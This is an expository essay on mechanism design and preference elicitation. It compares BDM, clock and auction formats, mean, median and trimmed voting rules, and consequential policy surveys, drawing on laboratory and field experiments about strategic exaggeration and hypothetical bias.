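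The BDM procedure fails this test. Suppose a seller has a card worth $2 to her and offers go up to $6. If she asks for $2, she ends up with $2 at worst, and if she asks for $4, she sells for $6 at best, so asking for $4 could look better. To see that it isn't, she has to notice that she would also get the $6 by asking for $2, and that the two prices lead to different results only when the offer is between $2 and $4.

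A clock can make this easier. Suppose the experimenter draws a secret offer and then counts down from $6. The seller can stop the clock at any time and keep her card. If the clock reaches the secret offer first, she sells at that price. The result is the same as in the BDM procedure if her stated price is the price at which she would stop the clock. But when the clock shows $4, she only has to decide whether to stop now and keep a card worth $2 to her, or to continue and stop at $2 if necessary. Continuing gives her at least $2, so it can't be worse. Once the clock falls below $2, any sale would bring her less than the card is worth, so she should stop.

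The theory has some support from auctions. In a second-price auction, bidders do best to bid their true value, but this isn't obvious in Li's sense. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and it is obvious that a bidder should stay in until the price reaches her value. Drichoutis and Nayga report that Li found people played the best strategy significantly more often in the clock auction, although the two auctions are strategically equivalent.

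Drichoutis and Nayga's experiment shows that a rule can be easy to follow without being obviously strategyproof. Mental effort and ability mattered less under the first-price rule, which isn't strategyproof at all, than under the BDM rules. People may find it easier to think about a rule that pays them what they ask for. Drichoutis and Nayga mention that Google gave simplicity and transparency as reasons for switching an advertising auction from second-price to first-price rules. But a rule that respondents understand better doesn't help a researcher if it gives them a reason to misstate their value.

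### Comparing the formats

Brown, Liu and Tsoi tested simpler procedures against the BDM under the same laboratory conditions in *Is There a Better Way to Elicit Valuations than the BDM?* As in the earlier experiments, sellers knew exactly what their item was worth. Some used a descending clock, which is obviously strategyproof. Others used the BDM with extra steps to help them understand how their payment depended on the price. A third group responded to a list of falling prices that the experimenters presented dynamically instead of all at once.

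None of the three produced more accurate values than the BDM procedure, although the price list seemed to reduce misconceptions about the rules. Brown and his co-authors point out that these results contradict earlier theory and online experiments, which had favoured the clock and the extra steps. The clock's result counts against obviousness as a cure for BDM errors, but it doesn't contradict Li's findings in auctions, where people face rival bidders instead of a random price.

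A second-price auction did somewhat better in the online experiments of Drichoutis and colleagues. Each seller in a group of four named a price, and the one who named the lowest sold her card at the second-lowest price. The analysis covered 428 people in groups without computer players.

| | BDM procedure | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 15.5% | 20.0% |
| Within 5% of the true value | 24.7% | 27.5% |
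| Within 10% of the true value | 30.9% | 42.9% |
| Average error | 29 cents too high | 16 cents too low |

The auction's advantage of 12 percentage points in the third row is the largest. But more than half of the auction prices were still off by over 10%, and participants in the auction tended to ask too little instead of too much. The cards also had different values in the two experiments, and the auction requires several people to take part at once, so other researchers may not find the same advantage.

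In an experiment with healthy snack bars, people found a price list easier to understand and answer than the BDM question, although the two formats took about as long and produced similar values. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) recommends describing the BDM procedure as a list of choices between two options. Experimenters often describe it as an auction instead, which may encourage people to think like bidders.

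The share of correct answers was much higher in Zurich (70%) than in Cason and Plott's classrooms (16.7%). Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a correct answer on the Zurich list could mean any value between 8 and 9 francs, whereas Cason and Plott allowed an error of only five cents. The Zurich students also saw the payoff of every choice, so the list may not account for all of the remaining difference. Späth mentions a field experiment in Uganda in which about 86% of bids were rational under the ordinary BDM procedure, so that format alone can't explain why so many people elsewhere make mistakes.

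No format is clearly best, and the same format can do well in one study and badly in another. Späth suggests that researchers first offer people a card of known value to check whether they understand the instructions. In his experiment, people who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to name a best price, but this may be because careful people both read more slowly and answer better.

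A researcher could also drop everyone who misprices the card, as the Zurich team did in part of its analysis. But Drichoutis and Nayga found that people with lower reasoning scores made more mistakes, so those who remain may not represent the population she wants to study. Späth considers it promising to ask people to value a benchmark good as well. Someone who overstates the value of one good may overstate the other too, so the researcher can use the benchmark answer to correct the first without dropping anyone.

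## Why do people exaggerate when their answers are averaged?

Someone who misprices a $2 card loses a little of her own money and affects nobody else. But when a group combines its members' answers into a single decision, a false answer changes the outcome for everyone and may benefit the person who gives it. Suppose five colleagues set the office thermostat to the average of the temperatures they ask for, which can be anything from 15 to 25 °C. Four ask for 20. If the fifth wants 21 and says so, the average is 20.2. If she asks for 25, the average is 21, the temperature she wants.

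The colleagues are using the mean rule, which sets a group's outcome at the average report. The fifth colleague likes 21 degrees best, and she likes other temperatures less the further they are from this peak on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Her report makes up a fifth of the average, so she has to change it by five degrees to move the outcome by one. If she expects the average to miss her peak, she can bring it closer by exaggerating her report. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton complained that averaging gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness".

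Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, work out the best report in general. On a scale from 0 to 1 with n people, let A be the sum of the other people's reports divided by n. A person's menu then runs from A, if she reports 0, to A + 1/n, if she reports 1. If her peak p lies in that range, she gets it by reporting n(p − A). Her best report is 0 if p is below the range and 1 if it is above. The mean rule therefore fails the menu test, because the truth is her best report only if her peak is at an end of the scale or equals the average of the others' reports.

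### Where the exaggeration stops

The other colleagues can exaggerate too. Once the fifth has asked for 25, any of the four who wanted 20 can bring the average back to 20 by asking for 15. If people could ask for any temperature, two colleagues who prefer different temperatures could keep exaggerating more and more forever, because each could always move the average back to the one she prefers. This stops only because the scale is limited, so one of them eventually can't ask for anything more extreme.

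Renault and Trannoy show how far people exaggerate in equilibrium. Anyone whose peak is above the outcome must report the top of the scale, because otherwise she could gain by raising her report. Likewise, anyone whose peak is below the outcome must report the bottom. Only a person whose peak is exactly the outcome can report something in between, so if no two people share a peak, at most one person does. There is also only one possible equilibrium outcome. If there were a second, higher one, no more people would be trying to raise it than the first, so the reports couldn't have a higher average.

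*Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) gives an example of five people with peaks of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. If all five are honest, the average is 0.39. In equilibrium they report 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the average is 0.40. Nobody can move the average closer to their peak, because the three who want it lower already report the minimum of 0 and the two who want it higher already report the maximum of 1.

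All five reports are false, yet the outcome moves by only 0.01 because exaggerations in opposite directions nearly cancel out. This does little harm if the group only needs a decision. But a researcher who wants to know what the five people prefer learns only which side of 0.40 each of them is on.

The equilibrium outcome for any group is a median. With five people, it is the median of their five peaks and the four numbers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Those four numbers are the averages that result when one, two, three or four people report 1 and the rest report 0. If the median is somebody's peak, that person gets exactly what she wants. With peaks of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1, for instance, the median is 0.36, and the person with that peak reports 0.8 to bring the average to 0.36.

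The exaggerations don't always cancel out. If the peaks are 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, honest reports average 0.41, but the equilibrium reports are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.60. The average rises because the two people at the low end have much less room to exaggerate than the other three. In a large group with an average peak of 0.5, the equilibrium outcome can be anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.71. It reaches the upper limit if 71% of people want 0.71 and everyone else wants 0. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, calculate bounds of this kind and find that when the average peak is near the centre, the range is narrower than under majority voting.

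Some tax systems work like a mean rule. Renault and Trannoy report that households in Ontario, Canada, could choose whether their property tax went to the public school board or to a separate one. The separate schools' share of the money was then an average of the households' choices, weighted by the tax each paid. Someone who thinks these schools should get 30% of the money, but expects them to get only 10%, should send them all of her own tax.

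Renault and Trannoy nevertheless see a case for averaging. Suppose one community wants only Arabic schools and a slightly smaller one wants only Hebrew schools. A majority vote would give all the money to the Arabic schools, although both communities pay taxes. Averaging would fund both kinds of school, and nobody would need to exaggerate, since everyone's peak is already at an end of the scale.

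### Why the median is safe

The median rule sets the outcome at the middle report. Suppose four of five people report 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. The fifth person can move the median anywhere from 0.25 to 0.65, but not outside that range. If her peak is 0.4, reporting it makes the outcome 0.4. If her peak is 0.05, reporting it makes the outcome 0.25, the closest she can get. Reporting 0 would make no difference, and reporting more than 0.25 would move the outcome further away.

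The same reasoning applies to any set of reports, so the rule is strategyproof for people with single-peaked preferences. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, credit the result to Duncan Black and to Hervé Moulin's 1980 paper. The result requires an odd number of people. If the number is even and the group averages the two middle reports, one of the people in the middle may again gain by exaggerating.

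The result also depends on the shape of people's preferences. Suppose the scale is the share of a hospital's cost that a town will pay. A resident wants a complete hospital, but she would rather have none than half of one. If the other four reports are the same as before, a truthful report of 1 leads to an outcome of 0.65, which pays for an expensive, unfinished hospital. If she reports 0, the outcome is 0.25, which wastes less money.

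The median doesn't depend on how far people are from the middle. If three people want 0 and two want 1, the outcome is 0, whereas averaging would give 0.4. A group that prefers the mean rule's equilibrium outcome can still get it from truthful reports by asking everyone for their peak, adding fixed reports of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and taking the median of all nine. In the earlier example, the outcome is 0.40 again. Nobody can influence the fixed reports, so exaggerating still doesn't help. This is an instance of the revelation principle, since the new rule uses truthful reports to produce the outcome people would have reached by exaggerating under the mean rule.

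### Why dropping the extremes doesn't help much

A common defence against exaggeration is to drop the most extreme reports and average the rest. Figure skating competitions drop the highest and lowest marks, and Louis and his co-authors call the resulting average the Olympic mean.

If the five people in the first example use the Olympic mean and the others are honest, the person with a peak of 0.05 can't gain by reporting 0, because the rule drops her report either way. But the person with a peak of 0.25 can. If she is honest, the rule averages 0.15, 0.25 and 0.65, and the outcome is 0.35. If she reports 0, the rule drops her report instead of the 0.05. It then averages 0.05, 0.15 and 0.65, and the outcome is about 0.28, which is closer to her peak.

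Louis and colleagues prove that as long as the rule averages more than one report, everyone whose peak differs from the equilibrium outcome still reports one end of the scale. They have to use a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no group could gain by changing their reports together, because otherwise almost anything could be an equilibrium under trimming. For instance, if all five people report 0.9, nobody can change the outcome alone, even if they all prefer 0.2.

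| Rule | Outcome if everyone is honest | Equilibrium reports | Equilibrium outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.39 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 |
| Olympic mean | 0.35 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.25, 1, 1 (among others) | 0.25 |

Trimming therefore leaves the reports as extreme as before and moves the outcome away from the centre of the scale, towards the median peak, so it would not make decisions more moderate. The journal version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of the person who does worst. This makes sense because the median peak minimises the total distance from everyone's peaks, even if a few people end up far from the outcome.

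Evidence from real panels is more favourable to trimming. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied 29,383 scores that experts from different countries gave in competitions. Experts gave their compatriots significantly higher scores in panels without trimming, but this favouritism was generally not significant in panels with trimming. This is consistent with the theory if most experts on a panel have no compatriot to favour and score honestly, because trimming works well when only one expert exaggerates. It may work less well when the whole panel has a stake in the result.

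### Budgets with three or more items

A council dividing a budget between two projects can use the median of people's proposed shares, because one project's share determines the other's. With three projects, the medians may not add up to the budget. Suppose three people each want to split a budget of 100 equally between two projects, and each leaves out a different one. The median for every project is 50, so the council would have to spend 150.

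One remedy is to scale the medians up or down until they fit, but this gives people a new way to manipulate the outcome. Puppe and Rollmann give an example with five voters and a budget of 100:

| Voter | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| After scaling | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

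The medians add up to only 80, so the rule multiplies each of them by 100/80. Voter 1 wanted 60 for project C and gets 75. If she instead asks for 35, 35 and 30, the medians for A and B are still 10, but the median for C falls to 30. The total is now 50, so the rule doubles each median, giving 20, 20 and 60, exactly what she wanted.

On a single scale, nobody can pull the median towards her own peak by misreporting. Here voter 1 can, because her answer about project C also changes how much money goes to A and B. Rupert Freeman and his co-authors have designed other rules that are strategyproof for people who judge a budget by how much money would have to be moved between projects to turn it into their favourite.

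### Adding up scores

Groups also choose between options that don't lie on a scale, such as candidates or films. They can ask each person to score every option from 0 to 1 and pick the option with the highest total. A total is an average multiplied by the number of people, so people are again tempted to exaggerate.

Suppose a woman's honest scores are 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. What she should say about B depends on which option is its closest rival:

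| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others' total, first case | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | |
| With her honest scores | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | C |
| If she gives B a score of 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | B |
| Others' total, second case | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | |
| With her honest scores | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | B |
| If she gives B a score of 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | A |

In the first case, she overstates how much she likes B to keep out C, her least favourite. In the second, she understates it to help A. The group could learn something about the strength of her preference from an honest 0.6, but she does better to hide it both times. (Even if everybody were honest, the group couldn't be sure that one person's 0.6 meant as much as another's.) If there are only two options and everyone exaggerates, each person gives one option 1 and the other 0, so adding up the scores gives the same result as a majority vote.

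A cleverer formula wouldn't solve this. Under any strategyproof rule, a truthful answer gets a person her favourite of the outcomes available to her, given everyone else's answers. If the rule doesn't use chance and she is never indifferent between two options, that outcome depends only on how she ranks them, so the rule can't take into account whether she prefers A to B slightly or strongly.

Even rules that use only rankings are limited by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. If at least three outcomes are possible and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rules that always pick a single outcome without using chance are dictatorships. Strategyproof rules that aren't dictatorships each break one of these conditions. A majority vote between two options has only two outcomes, and drawing a dictator by lot uses chance. The median allows many outcomes, but it depends on single-peaked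 preferences, which exclude some rankings. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, nobody with such preferences can like both ends better than the middle. Payments that deter exaggeration also depend on people's preferences being restricted, in this case to those that favor more money over less.

The theorem doesn't show how often people will gain by misreporting, and adding a rule can change how often they do. *Consensus Seeking* (Franaszek and Lewandowski, 2025) studies juries that use a Borda count, in which each juror gives candidates points according to their rank. It adds a rule that excludes the juror whose scores lie furthest from the average. This gives jurors a reason to stay close to the average and is likely to reduce manipulation when they mostly agree about the candidates. But it also gives a juror who honestly holds an unusual opinion a reason to hide it.

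### Exaggeration in the laboratory

To test whether people exaggerate as much as the theory predicts, Louis and colleagues ran an experiment with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each round, the experimenters put students in new groups of five and gave each member a different position between 1 and 100. Each student then voted for a number in the same range, and earned 100 points minus the distance between the group's result and her position. The result was the mean of the votes for a third of the students, the Olympic mean for another third and the median for the rest. Students played up to 80 rounds.

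Students knew everyone's position. They had at least 20 seconds to vote and could change their votes during that time. Meanwhile, the screen showed the others' votes, the current outcome and what each student would earn. The table gives average distances in points.

| Rule | From outcome to equilibrium | From outcome to honest result | From outcome to centre of scale | From a student's vote to her position |
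|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.63 | 8.45 | 15.63 | 20.28 |
| Olympic mean | 6.30 | 9.41 | 20.28 | 19.53 |
| Median | 2.30 | 2.30 | 31.05 | 12.54 |

Under the mean and the Olympic mean, most votes were at either end of the scale, and outcomes were closer to the equilibrium than to the result of honest voting. In the 2019 version of the paper, the best prediction of the outcome gave a weight of 77% to the equilibrium and 23% to the honest result. Trimming made outcomes more extreme, as the theory predicts, and barely reduced the average exaggeration. The experimenters picked positions for which the rules should lead to different outcomes, so these figures come from groups in which the choice of rule matters.

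The median rule produced almost exactly the outcome that honest voting would have, even though some students exaggerated. Students in the middle position voted within 3 points of that position on average. Those in the two outermost positions voted about 19 points away from theirs, as far as they did under the mean rule. Exaggerating neither helped nor hurt them, since the median stays the same as long as they vote on the correct side of it. A researcher could therefore trust the outcome of a median vote even when the individual votes are unreliable.

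Puppe and Rollmann found that people were even less honest in a harder task. They put 120 people in Karlsruhe into groups of five and asked each group to divide a budget of 100 between three projects. The experimenters assigned each person a favourite division, and people earned more the closer their group's decision came to their favourite. Half the groups used the mean and half used the scaled median. People voted for five rounds knowing only their own favourite, and later for three rounds knowing everyone's.

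Under the mean rule, only 5.7% of votes were honest when the equilibrium vote was a false one. When people didn't know the others' favourites, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. About 36% of all votes matched the equilibrium exactly. People did worse when some people's equilibrium vote put all the money on a project other than their favourite.

Under the scaled median, 19% of votes were honest, although honesty was part of the simplest equilibrium for 18 of the 20 roles. About 60% of votes would have served the voter as well as any other if everyone else had been honest. Many people therefore gave false answers that gained them nothing, and some said afterwards that they had wanted to irritate the others. By contrast, nobody in voter 1's position in the example above found the false answer that would have got them exactly what they wanted. The scaled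 median also left people better off on average than the mean did, even though both rules have the same outcomes in the equilibria that Puppe and Rollmann considered most likely.

### A vote with real projects

Puppe and Rollmann then tested the rules outside the laboratory in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (2022). They invited 510 students by email to help divide donations between a bicycle repair workshop and a campus garden. They split the students into 30 groups of 17 and gave each group €100 to divide. Half the groups used the mean and half the median. The students voted once, online, and received no payment.

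74 students voted under the mean rule and 66 under the median rule. If those under the mean rule had voted strategically, nearly all of them would have given everything to one project. But across both rules, only 24 of 92 men and 4 of 46 women, about 20% overall, came within €1 of doing so. Some of these students may really have wanted to fund only one project. Puppe and Rollmann found no significant difference between the votes under the two rules.

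In a questionnaire after the vote, only 5 of the 74 students under the mean rule said they had voted untruthfully. Four had exaggerated in a way that fitted their expectations. One student, for example, wanted €85 for the workshop, expected it to get €51, and voted to give it €100. Under the median rule, 6 of 66 students said they had voted untruthfully, although they had less to gain by it. One of them explained he had taken an extreme position to give the garden's supporters more influence over the median.

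### Why students exaggerated less outside the laboratory

Puppe and Rollmann leave the cause of this difference to future research. Ignorance of what the others want seems to explain little of it. In the laboratory, people who didn't know the others' favourites were honest in only 21% of their votes in the first round, whereas 93% of the students under the mean rule in the field said they had been honest. To exaggerate under the mean rule, a student only needs to guess whether the average will be too high or too low for her, and the students had formed such guesses.

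Practice probably matters more. Honest votes became rarer from round to round in the laboratory, while students in the field voted only once. Even the 21% figure may understate beginners' honesty, because it includes people who had already voted several times with a different set of favourites.

The incentives were also much easier to see in the laboratory. In Cyprus, the screen showed students how each change to their vote would affect their earnings. A student who voted on the campus projects had to work out the advantage of exaggerating herself, and it was small. Suppose she wanted €70 for the workshop and expected four other voters to choose €50 on average. An honest vote would bring the workshop €54 and a vote for €100 would bring it €60, so exaggerating would move an extra €6 of somebody else's money to the workshop and earn her nothing.

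Some people may dislike lying. In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond pooled 90 experiments in which people privately observed a random outcome, such as a die roll, and were paid according to what they reported. Nobody could catch an individual liar, yet on average people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and his co-authors concluded that people want both to be honest and to appear honest.

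In the laboratory votes under the scaled median, many people gave false answers even when honesty would not have hurt them. Puppe and Rollmann take this as evidence against the idea that people tell the truth whenever they have nothing to lose by it. But a laboratory participant whose favourite division was assigned by the experimenter may see voting for a different one as a move in a game rather than a lie. A taste for honesty could have more effect on a student voting on her own campus, because she is stating her own opinion.

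The field results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Students who exaggerated may have been reluctant to admit it in the questionnaire. The similarity of the votes under the two rules is better evidence because it doesn't rely on what students said about themselves. However, a sample of 140 could miss a moderate difference, and the students who chose to vote without payment may have been unusually public-spirited.

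A student may not have a single peak to report. One of the five who admitted voting untruthfully under the mean rule said his true preference was an equal split, because he saw no reason why one project should be better for the community than the other. But he voted to give the workshop €80 because he would probably never use the garden.

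## How truthful are surveys that may decide a policy?

Unlike the students who divided money between campus projects, people who answer a government survey rarely know how their answers will affect the decision, because officials may follow them, weigh them against other things or ignore them. Economists use these surveys to value things that nobody buys, such as the survival of an endangered species, and courts admit the results as evidence in oil spill cases.

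In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2011) extend their 2007 analysis of what respondents gain by telling the truth. A survey is consequential if respondents believe their answers may affect a decision they care about. Otherwise, every answer leaves a respondent equally well off, so economic theory can't predict what she will say. She may still tell the truth, but she has no incentive to. Carson and Groves think most real surveys are consequential, because people wouldn't expect an agency to pay for a survey and then ignore it.

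Even in a consequential survey, the truth isn't always the best answer. That depends on the format of the question.

### A yes-or-no vote on a tax

Suppose a town asks residents whether it should build a park and charge every household $30. A woman who values the park at $40 gains $10 if the town builds it. Voting yes can only make the park more likely, so she should vote yes. If the charge were $50, the park would leave her $10 worse off, so she should vote no.

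Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, draw four conditions from Carson and Groves's work that together make a truthful vote the best one:

- The voter cares about the outcome.
- The authority can make people pay.
- The vote is a yes or no to a single project.
- More yes votes never make the project less likely, and sometimes make it more likely.

Let U₁ be the voter's utility if the project goes ahead and she pays for it, and U₀ her utility if it doesn't. Switching from a truthful vote to a false one changes her expected utility by

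(change in the chance of the project) × (U₁ − U₀).

If a respondent wants the project, a false no can only lower the chance that it goes ahead, and if she doesn't want it, a false yes can only raise that chance. Neither lie can increase her expected utility, however other people vote, so the rule is strategyproof. This holds for an advisory vote as well as a binding one.

Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, add that the vote must not influence any other offer. For example, a resident may prefer a large increase in the school budget to no increase, but vote against it because she expects the school district to then propose a smaller increase that she likes better.

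Like a decision to buy at a fixed price, however, a vote shows only roughly how much a person values something. Researchers therefore need large samples, with different people voting on different charges.

### Asking for an amount

The town could learn more by asking each household for the most it would pay. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it will build the park if the woman answers $0, and every dollar she adds raises the chance by a tenth of a percentage point. Her best answer then depends on who pays:

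| Her answer | Chance of the park | Her expected gain if she pays what she named | Her expected gain if others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| $20 | 62% | $12.40 | $24.80 |
| $40 | 64% | $0.00 | $25.60 |
| $100 | 70% | −$42.00 | $28.00 |

A town asks households how much they would pay for a new park. If it will charge each household the amount it names, a resident who wants the park should answer $0, because a higher answer would raise her bill but barely change the chance that the park is built. If a national fund will pay and the answers only decide whether the town builds the park, she should name the highest figure the town will take seriously, say $100. The town could therefore conclude that the park is worth nothing to her or that it is worth $100, even though her preference is the same in both cases.

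Open questions often leave out who will pay, so respondents have to guess. If the woman expects every household to pay the same $50, the park would cost her more than the $40 it is worth to her. An answer of $0 then counts against the park more than an honest $40. Carson and Groves expect many zeros for this reason, though some will come from people who really don't care about the park.

Some researchers show respondents a payment card, which lists many amounts to pick from. Carson and Groves suggest that the list makes people less certain about what the project will cost, and that this usually moves their best answer up towards their true value. But the card can't guarantee a truthful answer. Carson and Groves also doubt that the BDM procedure would work in a policy survey, because respondents may not believe that a government would let a random draw decide what to do with their answers.

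### Donations and new products

A charity might ask the same woman whether she would donate $30 towards the park. Saying yes doesn't oblige her to pay and may encourage the charity to launch an appeal. When the appeal comes, she can keep her money and hope that others give enough. She therefore has reason to overstate her value for the park in the survey and later give less than it is worth to her.

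Studies find that people promise larger donations in surveys than they actually give. Carson and Groves argue that this gap doesn't measure the survey's error, because actual donations are also a poor guide to what people value. The true value probably lies between the promised and actual amounts.

Shoppers have a similar reason to say they would buy a new product, since this may persuade a firm to launch it and they can decide later whether to buy. If the product is already on sale, they do better to seem unwilling to pay the current price, so that the firm might lower it. Carson and Groves report that surveys err in both directions.

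### Three or more options

Suppose a town offers a large park, a small park or no park, and each park comes with its own tax. One resident likes the large park best and the small one least. If he thinks the large park has no chance but the small one might win, he should vote for no park. The town would then record him as opposed to parks, even though the large park is his first choice.

He would have no reason to do this if he knew nothing about the other voters, but residents usually have some idea what their neighbours want. The problem also disappears in a special case. Suppose an agency runs four fishing sites and will close the one that gets the fewest votes. An angler who only visits the best site available should vote for her favourite, because she loses nothing unless that site closes.

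Researchers often ask people to vote on a series of projects. Vossler and colleagues show that voting truthfully is still a respondent's best strategy if the authority will carry out at most one project, exactly as described, and each vote affects only the chance of the project it concerns. Respondents may not believe these conditions hold. Someone who has seen a park offered at $20 may vote against it at $30, even if it is worth $40 to her, because she thinks the town could still offer it at $20.

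### Bohm's television programme

The Swedish economist Peter Bohm tested several payment rules in a 1972 study. He invited a random sample of Stockholm residents to a television studio, and 211 came. Each received 50 kronor and stated the most they would pay to see a new half-hour comedy programme. In five of the six groups, people understood that they would see it only if the stated amounts added up to enough.

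One group would have to pay the full amount they named, another a percentage of it, another a fixed 5 kronor, and another nothing. A fifth group didn't yet know which rule would apply. Self-interested people should have understated their value when they had to pay what they named, and overstated it when they paid nothing. Those two groups named 7.61 and 8.78 kronor on average, respectively. The difference was in the expected direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance, as were the other differences between the five groups. A sixth group, whose answers had no consequences, named 10.19 kronor on average.

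Bohm's result suggests that people may distort their answers less than theory predicts, perhaps because many dislike lying. But the groups were small, and in his instructions Bohm pointed out the temptation to misstate preferences and argued against it, so people might have been less truthful without that advice.

### A vote that might not count

If a yes-or-no vote is strategyproof, the chance that it counts shouldn't affect how people vote, as long as there is some chance. Carson and colleagues tested this in 2001 at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. They paid visitors $10 each to take part and had them decide in groups, by majority vote, whether everyone in the room would pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from a baseball game at which Cal Ripken Jr. broke a world record. In some groups, the experimenter would then roll a die to decide whether a majority yes vote was binding.

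| Chance that a successful vote is binding | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96 | 45.8% |
| 80% | 46 | 41.3% |
| 50% | 52 | 48.1% |
| 20% | 50 | 44.0% |
| 0% | 58 | 60.3% |

The share of yes votes hardly changed as the chance that the vote would count rose from 20% to 100% (p = 0.92), but it was higher when the vote couldn't count (p = 0.04). With only about 50 people in most groups, though, the experiment could have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

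In two other versions, everyone would get the stub free if the vote passed but the die made it non-binding. The share of yes votes rose to 58.2% when the chance of having to pay was 80%, and to 71.4% when it was 20%. Suppose a stub is worth $6 to someone. In the ordinary vote, she should vote against paying $10. With a 20% chance of having to pay, she gets the stub for an average of $2, so she should vote yes. Her vote is truthful because she wants the deal on offer, but it doesn't show that the stub is worth $10 to her.

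An earlier experiment by Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor found that the chance of a binding vote did affect the answers. People in Atlanta voted on paying for information booklets for poor households in New Mexico. Carson and colleagues suggest that voters may have thought a yes vote would also encourage other fundraising for the booklets, much as a yes vote in Tucson could bring a free stub. This could explain the conflicting results, but nobody asked the Atlanta voters what they believed.

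In *Consequentiality*, Carson, Groves and List (2014) extend the theory to people who don't follow expected utility, so Holt's objection to random payment need not undermine a vote of this kind. They also report a field experiment on voting whose results fit the theory.

### Hypothetical bias

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 77 studies of consumer goods, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt found that people stated values 21% higher on average when they didn't have to pay. The bias was larger when researchers inferred the values from choices than when they asked for them directly, contrary to what many market researchers had assumed.

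Hofstetter, Miller and colleagues propose correcting survey answers after they are collected, in *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2020). They use the BDM procedure as their benchmark for real payment. They assume that people overstate what a product is worth to them when they name an amount themselves, and that a yes-or-no question pulls their answer towards the price it mentions. Because the two formats distort answers in different ways, a firm can use one to correct the other. Hofstetter and colleagues report that in two online studies the corrected answers were accurate enough to guide pricing decisions.

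Other researchers try to prevent the bias by warning respondents that people say yes in surveys more often than they actually pay. Carson and Groves object that a respondent could take this to mean that the good disappoints people or that others will avoid paying. Either belief could make her less likely to say yes without making her answer more truthful.

They also reject the usual evidence for bias in policy surveys. Most experiments compare real payment with questions that respondents know are inconsequential. In their view, such experiments are not evidence about surveys that may affect a decision. They point out that survey results on referendums come close to the actual votes. Survey values for goods such as recreation sites also agree fairly well with values that economists infer from behaviour, and are slightly lower on average. These comparisons are good evidence against a general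 tendency to overstate values, but they can't establish whether respondents in a particular survey think their answers matter.

### Trees in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues studied this belief directly in 2009, with 220 volunteers in Quebec City. Each volunteer voted on 12 projects to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of 10 to 75 Canadian dollars. In three of the four groups, the votes could lead to a real planting that everyone in the room would pay for. The researchers told two of these groups how a project would be chosen, but didn't tell the third. They told the fourth group only that a government agency would receive the results.

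The three groups with real payments valued the projects similarly, whether or not they knew the rule. The survey group valued them more highly. For instance, it valued a 600-metre windbreak with three rows of trees at an estimated $59.63, compared with $45.05 for the real-payment group with the clearest rule.

After voting, people rated how strongly they believed that public authorities would take their choices into account. In the survey group, 25 of the 55 people answered "weakly" or less. When the researchers excluded them, the values of the remaining 30 no longer differed significantly from those of any group that paid. Their values may still have differed, because a comparison with only 30 people could miss a moderate difference. But across the full survey group, people with a stronger belief put a lower value on each extra metre of trees.

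In Tucson, a 20% chance of a binding vote worked as well as certainty, but in Quebec a weak belief in one's influence didn't seem to be enough. Perhaps some people who answered "weakly" thought they had no influence. The Quebec survey also didn't explain how the government would collect the money for a wider policy, so some people may have doubted they would ever pay.

Vossler and colleagues found little sign of strategic voting. Only one person in the survey group reported changing a vote because of how others might vote, compared with 13 of the 52 who faced real payments under an unknown rule. The researchers suspect that people couldn't see how to gain from a false answer, and warn that people might look harder for a way on a hotly debated issue.

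### Does the belief shape the answer, or the answer the belief?

Sorting respondents by whether they believe the survey will influence policy is risky because that belief is self-reported and may depend on what they want. A supporter of a park may say that the town will listen because she hopes it will, while an opponent may reassure himself that nothing will come of the survey.

Suppose 50 of 100 residents want the park and 50 don't, and all vote truthfully. Afterwards, 40 of the supporters but only 20 of the opponents say they believe the survey matters. Among the 60 believers, 67% voted yes, compared with 25% of the other 40. A researcher who kept only the believers would overestimate support for the park, although the belief had no effect on anyone's vote.

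Whitehead and Cockerill tested for this problem in a survey about water conservation in western North Carolina. They assigned the size of the proposed tax at random, so it couldn't reflect how much a respondent already trusted the government. They found that the belief was endogenous to the hypothetical vote, so researchers can't treat it as an independent cause of how people vote.

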